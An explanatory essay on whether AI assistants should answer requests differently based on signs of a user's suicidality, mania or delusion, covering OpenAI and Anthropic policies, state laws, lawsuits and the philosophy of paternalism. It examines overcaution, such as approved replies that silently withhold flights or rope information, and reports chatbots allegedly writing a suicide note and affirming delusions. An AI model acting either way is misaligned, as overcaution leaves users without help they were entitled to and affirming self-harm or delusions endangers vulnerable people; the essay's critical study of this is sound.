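# Should an AI assistant's willingness to help depend on signs of the user's mental state?

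## What it means for help to depend on a user's state of mind

Companies that offer AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude to the public decide which requests the assistants should answer and how. Most of their rules for this concern what a request asks for and what harm an answer could do. Newer rules direct the assistant to also watch for signs that the user is suicidal, delusional or manic, and to respond differently when those signs appear, sometimes by leaving out help that anyone else would have received.

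Three invented requests in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) show what such rules look like in practice. The document sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The requests come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently in August 2026.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern for the user's safety and points to a mental health professional and a crisis line, without saying where to buy rope. The disapproved reply sympathises about the job and then suggests hardware stores. OpenAI faults it for ignoring the implication of self-harm.

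In another example, a user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep and are getting closer to "universal truths", and asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the user's energy and lack of sleep, suggests rest, and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, but doesn't list any flights. The disapproved reply cheers the user on and lists flights.

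The remaining user says that the newscasters on television can read their thoughts. OpenAI approves a reply that takes the experience seriously, mentions that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters' words ever failed to match the user's thoughts. It disapproves of a reply that agrees with the user. The user requested nothing, so the approved reply withholds no help. In a variant, the user asks why the newscasters might be targeting them, and the approved reply declines to give reasons. An assistant would have to make up such reasons no matter who asked, so this case concerns only what the assistant affirms.

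The rope and Iceland replies both withhold help, which means refusing a request or leaving out part of an answer that another user would have received. The assistant doesn't disclose this in either reply. The would-be traveller gets a few kind sentences about sleep and has to notice that the assistant never searched for flights. The disapproved Iceland reply both feeds the user's excitement and finds the flights, so the examples don't show whether a calm reply that raises the missing sleep and still finds the flights would be approved.

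### Tone, help, and telling someone else

An assistant that notices a worrying sign can do at least three quite different things. People tend to discuss them as one thing, "intervening" or "safeguarding", which makes the arguments hard to follow.

An assistant can change its tone and the support it offers. In the newscaster examples, only these change. OpenAI approves a gentle, curious reply to the untroubled user, but rates the same reply lower when the user adds that the experience is stressing them, because it doesn't respond to the distress. A mistake here does fairly little harm. Someone who was fine receives a helpline number they didn't need and may feel patronised.

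An assistant can decide whether to help based on signs of the user's mental state. If it misreads those signs and refuses, the user doesn't get the help they came for. Suppose someone says they can't pay the rent and asks about rope. They may be moving out and want to tie a mattress to the roof of a car. The unpaid rent makes the request alarming, but it also explains why they need the rope.

The system can also tell someone outside the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature available since May 2026. The user names a person, who has to agree. If the user later talks about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT warns that it may notify that person, and a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If the team sees a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but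 none of the chat. A mistaken notification discloses something private and can't be undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits how far the assistant should act on its own. In one example, a user is frightened of a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI classes the reply "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping.

An assistant can change its tone, offer a helpline number, refuse a request, or alert someone else, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, it can give a user a helpline number and still find the flights they asked for, or it can refuse coldly without alerting anyone. An argument for being warm toward a person who seems unwell therefore doesn't by itself justify refusing them, and most of the hard questions are about refusal.

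### The conditions, in plain terms

In psychosis, a person loses contact with part of the reality that other people share. They may hear voices, think in ways too disorganised to follow, or have delusions. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with full conviction despite plain evidence against it, and that others of the same culture or religion do not share. The belief about the newscasters is a classic example. A person can have a single delusion and otherwise manage their life well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* accordingly treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

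Mania, the defining feature of one form of bipolar disorder, is a period of abnormally elated or irritable mood and high energy, usually lasting a week or more. People in a manic episode sleep very little without feeling tired, think and talk fast, and often make decisions about money, sex or travel that they would not otherwise make and may later regret badly. A suicidal crisis typically lasts hours or days, during which thoughts of suicide become so intense that the person may act on them. Many people think about suicide without ever reaching that point.

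Fixation is an intense, lasting preoccupation with a person, a grievance or an idea that crowds out the rest of someone's life. It isn't a diagnosis, and many harmless people would fit this description for a year or two of their lives.

### A diagnosis, a sign and an intention

Here, a mental-state cue is anything in a conversation or stored memory that suggests how the user's mind is working. These cues are evidence of very different things, so a policy that treats them all alike will soon lead to mistakes.

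A disclosure is the user's own statement that they have a psychiatric condition. Someone who writes "I have bipolar disorder, find me flights to Iceland" has disclosed part of their medical history, but may have been well for ten years. An acute sign is an indication of a present crisis, delusion or manic episode, such as two sleepless nights and talk of universal truths. People can show acute signs without having a diagnosis to disclose, as in a first episode. Stokel-Walker's *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* describes Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness. After more than 300 hours of conversation with chatbots, Brooks became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could power a levitation beam. A rule based on diagnoses would have missed him, while still applying to the person looking for flights, even if they were well.

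A stated intent to harm is different again, because the assistant doesn't have to infer anything about the user's mental health. OpenAI gives a pair of examples. When a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. When another user asks for help building such a bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse to do the same calculation, because this user has stated the purpose. Giving different answers to the same question is not new or, in this form, very controversial.

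The person asking about rope stated no such intention. OpenAI's approved reply is based on inferring a possible purpose from the person's hardship. The Iceland reply is based on a suspicion that the traveller's judgement is impaired and that they would not choose to take tomorrow's flight after a week of proper sleep, though no one supposes they mean any harm. Possible suicidal intent and possibly impaired judgement are separate grounds for withholding help, and each needs its own defence.

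### Requests that serve most people well

Asking where to buy rope and asking for cheap flights are both dual-use requests, meaning that the answers serve ordinary purposes for nearly everyone who asks but could contribute to harm in a few cases. The wording of the request doesn't distinguish those cases, so an assistant that tries to identify them has to use other evidence, such as signs of the user's state of mind. When a request has no ordinary use, the user's state of mind hardly matters to whether the assistant should help. For example, OpenAI's models should decline a direct question about ways to die by suicide, whether or not the person sounds calm.

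The harms differ greatly in severity, though. A wrong answer about rope might contribute to a death, while one about a trip to Iceland might cost someone their savings, or lead to something worse if the episode continues far from home. The trip might equally turn out to be odd but harmless, and even enjoyable.

### How an assistant comes to hold a cue

A language model has only text to go on, and the cue can reach it, or reach the system around it, by several routes.

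In the OpenAI examples, the cue is in the same message as the request. This arrangement is the simplest and the fairest to the user, who wrote both and can see what might have prompted the reply.

The cue can also come from earlier in the conversation, since a model works from more than the latest message. A remark made on Monday can bear on a request made on Thursday in the same chat. But the model may no longer see that remark. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant material, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Often no single message is alarming, so a check on the latest message alone would miss the risk. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that risk frequently builds up over hundreds of exchanges across days or weeks, through growing certainty, lost sleep and withdrawal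 from other people.

Some assistants save facts from one conversation and supply them to the model in later ones, so what a user says about their mental state in March could affect an answer in October about flights. By then the user may have recovered, or forgotten mentioning it.

Companies can also use classifiers, separate programs that score messages for signs such as self-harm. A score can change what happens next without the user being able to see it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), by October 2025 the company was automatically routing parts of conversations that showed acute distress to different models. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but few people in acute distress will think to ask. A classifier can also alert a human reviewer without changing how the model replies, so a company's systems can detect a cue that its assistant never acts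 on.

### Two deaths

That possibility is partly why the question became urgent in 2025, when reports and lawsuits described people who had confided in chatbots before they died. Two of the cases are unusually well documented.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a log of her ChatGPT conversations on her laptop. It ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared it with NPR. Most of it is about ordinary things like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry about suicidal thoughts that she was hiding from her parents, her best friend and her actual therapist. The bot praised her courage and advised her to seek professional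 help, make a safety plan and call the 988 crisis line, though nobody knows whether she called. ChatGPT at first refused to write her suicide note, but later wrote it.

The log shows all of that, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Reiley believes her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and might still be alive, which is plausible but impossible to check. The family chose not to sue.

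The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said the bot was answering Rottenberg's request and not necessarily "the state of mind that she was in". Whiteside mostly found conversation lacking. A therapist who knew about the suicidal thoughts would have discussed them first, asking when they came, what happened before them, and why Rottenberg did not want to tell anyone. Apart from the note, Whiteside's criticism concerns support and reaching other people. It gives little reason to think that refusing Rottenberg more often would have helped her.

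Adam Raine's case bears more directly on withholding help. Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's (2025) summary, they allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death. In their complaint, they also allege that it gave him information about methods and that OpenAI had signs of his state of mind. According to the account reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

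OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the court, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported, the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, as LexisNexis reported, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts. Raine's death and the long run of conversations before it are established, but the court must decide what the chatbot contributed. In late 2026, families' suits against OpenAI were still in progress in San Francisco, according to KQED. The two sides' central claims could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still provide information it should have withheld.

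AI companies face pressure to loosen restrictions as well as to tighten them. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care about mental health and could now relax the restrictions in most cases. Less than two weeks later the company extended its rules on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Stokel-Walker worries that blocking everyone who voices a mental health concern could push some of them toward more harm, or toward already overstretched services.

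The question is whether an assistant may answer the same words from two people differently because of what it believes about their minds. Here, "believes" is shorthand for whatever the system has inferred, stored or scored about a user, rightly or wrongly. The question is hard because the assistant never observes a state of mind. Morrin points out that two people can write much the same thing while one is agitated and rigid and the other is settled and open to doubt.

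## What company rules and the law now tell assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish long documents on how their assistants should behave. Both companies want the assistant to notice when a user seems unwell and to respect an adult's right to make their own choices, but they balance these aims differently. State laws and lawsuits also put pressure on the companies, mostly toward more caution.

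### OpenAI's text on self-harm, delusions and mania

OpenAI released the current *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, after a smaller revision in August. The new version groups its guidance under core values, as OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

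OpenAI's release notes for both 2026 revisions, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), don't mention the section on self-harm, delusions and mania. But they mention changes to "some behavioral defaults", so the October 2025 wording is worth checking against the current text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the differences and found the new document much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

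Each rule in the *Model Spec* has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. No message in a conversation, even one from OpenAI, can override a "root" rule. A user can override a "user" rule by explicitly asking, and even a hint can override a "guideline". To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, but the 2025 text places the section on self-harm, delusions and mania at root. A separate section on supporting people in mental health discussions is at the user level, so a user who dislikes the sympathetic manner can ask the assistant to drop it. Someone with bipolar disorder can't opt out of the rule on mania, even after years of good health. They can only explain their situation and hope that the assistant no longer sees signs of mania.

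The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. This applies even when users have said nothing about suicide, if "context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's safety or life". OpenAI mentions indirect statements, such as saying that everyone might be better off without them, and ambiguous statements that come with worrying details about distress or a means of harm. The rope example sets a much lower bar than "strongly suggests" implies, because most people who are behind on rent and want rope want it for something ordinary. A model that learns from the example will therefore refuse more often than one that learns from the quoted wording.

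The assistant should try to recognise possible signs of delusions and mania, respond "safely and empathetically", and avoid affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. The prohibition on enabling applies to self-harm. The section doesn't include an instruction to withhold ordinary help from someone who seems manic. That instruction comes only from the Iceland example, in which the approved reply leaves out the flights. A developer who read the rule without the example could reasonably build an assistant that mentions the user's lack of sleep and then searches for flights.

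### Where OpenAI's rules conflict

Elsewhere in the 2025 text, OpenAI says that if a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids helping, the assistant should typically "assume best intentions" and comply. The assistant should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, OpenAI disapproves of a reply that asks whether the user really means to build a bomb.

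The likely reason for the ban is that people with bad intentions will lie and everyone else will feel accused. That reasoning is weaker for suicide, because a person in crisis may well answer honestly, and someone who is moving house would say so and get directions to a hardware shop. The ban is in the section on illicit behaviour, so it doesn't clearly apply to self-harm, but the approved rope reply doesn't ask what the rope is for either. The assistant withholds the directions because of a suspicion that one question might have cleared up.

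OpenAI has since moved further from assuming the best. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to infer possible harmful intent from earlier parts of a conversation and to refuse requests that would look ordinary by themselves. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about worrying moments in earlier chats for ChatGPT to use in later ones. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania or delusions, so it would affect the person who wants rope and probably not the traveller.

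The fairness rule, also at root level, tells the assistant to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and apply the same standards to similar situations. OpenAI illustrates it with two students, Mike and Maria, who hand in the same proof and should get the same mark. The rule doesn't settle whether a user's statement that they have bipolar disorder is relevant context or an irrelevant detail. When a person asks for flights and shows no other sign of trouble, the diagnosis seems closer to an irrelevant detail, like the students' names. Two nights without sleep seem much more relevant. The rule also allows differences based on protected traits where these are "legally or contextually required", and a cautious company could use "contextually" to justify many differences in treatment.

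When two root rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. That makes sense for an agent that might delete files or move money. But in a conversation, inaction most naturally means not giving the user what they asked for. If the fairness rule favours listing the flights and the mania rule favours leaving them out, the model would leave them out.

OpenAI also says that if its own or a developer's instructions materially change how the assistant should respond, the assistant must not apply them quietly in a way that misleads the user. In one example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI disapproves of a reply that simply gives kilometres and approves of one that first tells the user it can't answer in miles. By that standard, the Iceland reply should at least tell the user that the assistant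 isn't going to search for flights. This applies even if the omission is obvious and misleads nobody, since the same is true of an answer in kilometres.

Under the rules on mental health conversations, the assistant should not provide diagnoses, but it should look for signs of mania. It can do both by mentioning a user's missed sleep without naming a condition. It should also "never change or quit the conversation", an instruction that later became evidence in a lawsuit.

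### What the October 2026 version adds

Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that bears directly on the Iceland case. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse. OpenAI says the model should consider how users might feel after more information or thought. For example, it can point out that they may regret sending an angry email and help them reflect. But it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

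If the assistant followed this passage in the Iceland case, it would mention the two sleepless nights, ask whether the trip could wait, and find the flights if the user still wanted to go. The reply that OpenAI approved in 2025 does only the first of these. Defenders of that reply could say that the new passage is written for people who can reflect, and that mania can take that ability away. But the passage, as Mowshowitz quotes it, makes no exception for such people, and a policy that needs one should state it openly.

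Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do in a hard case. The older Iceland pair has a similar weakness, because the disapproved reply has two faults.

The new version also includes several pages on using memory and other context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Silent adjustment works well when the assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian, but badly when it remembers that they had a difficult week in March, because a user who can't see why an answer has changed can't correct the assistant if it is wrong.

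All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies on rules of action. Anthropic explains its reasons at length and leaves more of the decision to the model.

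Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wants, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic says Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. It also counts excessive caution as a failure, including refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, lecturing people who didn't ask for advice, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

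For ambiguous requests, the constitution recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude should help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm or is very useful to the rest.

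The exercise allows Claude to answer the same request differently when a message contains signs of the user's mental state, because those signs change which group of people Claude is deciding for. Thousands of people ask for cheap flights to Iceland, and nearly all of them should get a list. Far fewer add that they haven't slept for two nights, feel close to universal truths and must leave tomorrow, and a much larger share of that group may be unwell. The right answer for them depends on how many really are manic and on how a refusal would affect them.

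Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about what an assistant should tell users when it refuses a request. Whatever instructions a business gives it, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. If Claude decided not to search for flights, for example, it would have to say so. It should also direct people to emergency services when life is at risk, regardless of the business's instructions.

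Anthropic gives Claude more specific instructions in its system prompts, the text it places before each conversation in its own apps and publishes on its website. Since 2025 these prompts have covered users who may be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality without realising it. Claude should avoid reinforcing their beliefs and share its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or talking down to the person. It can also suggest speaking to a professional or someone they trust. This instruction is about honesty and tone, and doesn't mention refusing ordinary requests.

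The prompts go further on self-harm. By early 2026 they told Claude that when someone mentions emotional distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, it should address the distress and not provide the information. This rule is broad, because many everyday facts could be used that way and many people mention a hard week. Under the prompts, Claude would treat the rope request much as OpenAI's model does, although someone who read only the constitution might expect it to weigh the person's circumstances and perhaps help. The two companies start from different philosophies but have nearly the same rule for possible suicide risk. For mania, only OpenAI's published example withholds ordinary help.

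Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude's consumer app. In December 2025, the company said the classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts in active conversations, including fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with links to a helpline or other human support. The banner doesn't change Claude's answer, so it has little effect on a novelist who triggers it by mistake.

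Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit instructions for suicide and other forms of self-harm. The rule concerns the content of an answer and applies regardless of the user's apparent mental state.

### The cost to other users, and the separate rules for teenagers

When Sam Altman promised in an October 2025 post to relax ChatGPT's restrictions, he acknowledged that they had made it less useful and less enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. A day later, he added that OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults but would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else.

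Together, these statements provide the best practical argument for paying attention to signs of a user's mental state. A company worried about a small number of vulnerable users can restrict everyone, or it can try to identify those users and restrict only them. The second approach spares most people restrictions they never needed. But the people the system flags, rightly or wrongly, are still restricted, and they are fewer and less able to complain.

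OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in self-harm, dangerous activities, substance misuse, sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, and efforts to conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should act early, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In August 2026, OpenAI added detail on how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

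Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT should help an adult who asks for help with a short story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager, even in creative writing. Meta also said that year that it was training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert resources and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them.

These rules give different people different answers to the same words, and few people object, partly because societies already restrict what minors can do and partly because age can be checked. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and an adult whom it wrongly places in the teenage group can verify their age to leave it. A user wrongly judged to be manic has no document that proves otherwise and can only argue, and a system designed to detect mania may treat a long, indignant message as more evidence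 of it.

### What state laws require

New York and California passed the earliest state laws that require chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users. Both laws cover "companion" chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Whether they also cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT depends on how a court reads the definitions, and a cautious company will assume that they do.

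New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service. It must also remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. They must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for legal fees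 and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Neither law mentions delusions or mania, and neither requires a chatbot to refuse an ordinary request because the user seems distressed. An assistant that gives a suicidal user a helpline number and then answers an unrelated question about tax can comply with both. A request like the one for rope is harder, because California's phrase about preventing self-harm content can be read in two ways. It most naturally covers only material about suicide, but it could extend to any fact that might help a suicidal person harm themselves. A company's lawyers have good reason to worry about the broader reading.

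Companies must tell California how many referrals they issued, but not how many went to people who were never at risk, or how many users got a referral instead of an answer. A large number may therefore look reassuring even if the company refers everyone who mentions a bad day.

Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited companies since August 2025 from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A general assistant that talks a distressed user through their thoughts probably isn't offering therapy, but the legal risk grows as the conversation becomes longer and more skilful. The legally safest response under all three laws is a short expression of concern and a phone number, which may not be what helps the person most.

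### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI under ordinary product liability and negligence law. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users about its dangers and didn't take reasonable care. They asked for damages and for a court order requiring changes. Among other things, ChatGPT would have to refuse questions about suicide methods, without letting users get around the refusal, and automatically end conversations in which those methods come up.

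In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. They cite the *Model Spec* as part of their evidence. They say OpenAI once had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, then in May 2024 told it not to change the subject or end such conversations. OpenAI presents the instruction that the parents consider negligent as a way to support users, and it disapproves of changing the subject when a user is suicidal. If the court ordered what the parents want, OpenAI would have to drop the instruction, at least for conversations about methods.

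OpenAI argues, among other defences, that Raine broke its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The case remains undecided, and similar suits have multiplied quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. California courts are now handling many of the earlier suits together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the new plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and harmed other people's mental health.

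Some lawsuits involve conditions other than suicidal crisis. In one, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a California man with bipolar disorder says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that because it lacked safeguards, it drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He mainly objects to what the chatbot affirmed. A rule against reinforcing delusions would address that complaint without requiring the chatbot to refuse him anything it gives other users.

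Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general, and Florida had already sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. As examples of harm, they cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly promoted or failed to discourage suicide or violence, or encouraged paranoia and delusions. Such a charge depends heavily on what the company promised. If a company publishes a precise rule and then breaks it, its opponents can quote the rule against it, so these suits may encourage vague policies as well as cautious ones.

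Courts have said little yet about how far the duty extends. After her son's suicide, a mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, before any trial. In another Florida case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court rejects that argument, companies will have a strong reason to look for danger signs in far more conversations.

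### Why liability rewards withholding

If a distressed person dies after an assistant answers them, there is a transcript of the conversation, and the grieving family often has a lawyer. Someone who was only moving house and is refused help will be annoyed and use a search engine instead. Hardly anyone sues over a refusal, and few could show damages worth a lawyer's time.

An invented example shows how this can distort a policy. Suppose a million people in some distress ask an ordinary question, and ten of them later die by suicide whatever the assistant does. Five of the families sue, and each suit costs the company $2 million to fight or settle. Answering has then cost the company $10 million, or $10 per user, far more than it earns from one answer. Refusing everyone might have avoided most of that cost, but it would have saved nobody and left a million people without an answer.

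The numbers are deliberately chosen so that refusing prevents none of the ten deaths. If it prevented even a few, the refusals could easily be worth the inconvenience. The company's lawyers, however, would recommend refusing in both situations. A court is supposed to ask whether the answer contributed to the death, but that is expensive to litigate and hard to settle from a transcript, so the company has to pay for its defence even when the answer changed nothing.

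Companies also face pressure not to refuse too often. Users leave assistants that refuse too much, and Altman's post suggests OpenAI felt this pressure. Many of the complaints also concern flattery, emotional dependence and long conversations that continued after warning signs, so a company could refuse every question about rope and still lose those cases. A cold refusal that offers no support would also fall short of the New York and California laws.

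Lawmakers and courts could do more to balance the incentives. A legislature could protect companies that follow a published, independently reviewed crisis protocol, so that one ordinary answer doesn't expose them to a ruinous claim. SB 243 contains no such protection, and its duties add to those in other laws. Under a safe harbour, companies might write the weakest protocol that qualifies and then stop improving it. Requiring them to report false alarms and withheld answers alongside crisis referrals would make this harder to hide. Disability discrimination laws may also give some users a legal claim when they are refused help.

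Negligence law already has a way to account for the drawbacks of refusals. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In symbols, the precaution is required when B < P × L. Adding a refusal rule to a chatbot takes little engineering, so B is small if it includes only that work. B could become large if a court also counted the answers that other users would lose. P should be the probability that withholding an answer would prevent a death, which is much smaller than the probability that someone who received an answer later dies. A company that wants to defend a narrower rule in court will need evidence on both B and P, and will have to start collecting it before anyone sues.

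## When a person's state of mind can justify withholding help from them

Learned Hand's formula counts preventing an injury as a gain whether or not the person at risk wanted protection. That makes sense when a careless defendant has endangered someone else. When the only person at risk is the user who asked for help, the user's wishes matter too, and philosophers have long disagreed about when anyone may override those wishes.

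### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people answer to society only for conduct that affects others, a view now known as the harm principle. When someone risks only their own interests, other people may advise, persuade or avoid them, but not compel them.

Mill imagines a person about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, the official may seize the person and turn them back, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is only risky and there is time for a warning, the official should give one and let them decide.

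A chatbot almost always has time to warn someone. It can list flights for the would-be traveller to Iceland and say in the same message that two nights without sleep are worrying. So the emergency in the bridge example gives an assistant little reason to withhold help. But Mill also makes an exception for anyone who is a child, delirious, or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from reflecting properly. A warning is of little use to a person who can't weigh it. Mill doesn't explain how to recognise such a state.

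In *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the sale of poisons, the book's closest parallel to a request that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. Because people also buy poisons for innocent and useful purposes, a restriction aimed at a few buyers affects all of them. Mill rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He accepts a warning label because he thinks no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. The equivalent for an assistant is a full answer with a frank warning.

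### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's parenthesis into a theory in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. The more misinformation, excitement or clouded judgement affects the choice, the less voluntary it is. Soft paternalism allows others to interfere for a person's own good only when the choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is fully voluntary.

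Poor judgement alone doesn't justify soft paternalism. Feinberg says that a drunk or mentally ill person should be free to walk home across a safe street. The choice must also look harmful and be one that calm people would rarely make. Others may then presume that it isn't voluntary, but they must give the person a chance to prove them wrong. For example, a bystander may stop a man who is about to chop off his own hand. A tribunal should then decide whether the choice is really his, based on whether he is calm and competent and still wants to do it. It should not judge whether the choice is wise.

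Feinberg's other example is closer to an assistant's position, because it involves a request for help. A patient asks a doctor for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it would harm the patient. If the patient wrongly insists the drug is harmless, he isn't choosing the harm, so the refusal protects him from his own mistake. If he replies that he wants the harm, Feinberg presumes something is wrong until the patient convinces an independent panel otherwise. If he says the pleasure is worth the damage, he may simply be a hedonist, and Feinberg doesn't think the state can declare his philosophy sick.

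The doctor gives a reason each time, and what should happen next depends on the patient's answer. OpenAI's approved reply to the person who wants rope leaves out this exchange.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, describes two ways Feinberg later refined his view. Feinberg came to hold that a choice must be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. A tired, excited person might be fit to choose a holiday but not to choose to die. Feinberg also gave the present self authority over the future one. If young people knowingly take up smoking and regret it at sixty, their regret doesn't make the original choice involuntary. A company that justifies withholding help by arguing that users will thank it afterwards is therefore relying on hard paternalism, not soft paternalism.

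### What has to be true in an acute episode

Acute psychosis, mania and suicidal crisis look like strong cases for soft paternalism. The argument is that the episode has distorted the person's judgement, so the choice isn't really theirs. The episode will pass, so a refusal only postpones the choice until they can make it properly, and the possible harm is grave enough to justify the delay.

A person's state of mind can justify withholding help only if it affects the particular choice they want help with. Someone who believes that newscasters can read their thoughts may want a soup recipe for the same reason as anyone else. An assistant that becomes less useful to them in general treats one false belief as if it impaired every decision they make.

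The interference must also be temporary. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) reports that people with mania often recover the ability to make treatment decisions within about a month. But a refusal is temporary only if something ends it. In Feinberg's example, the man with the axe gets a hearing, whereas usually nobody checks whether an assistant was right to refuse. If a stored note causes the same refusal six months later, the company can no longer call it temporary.

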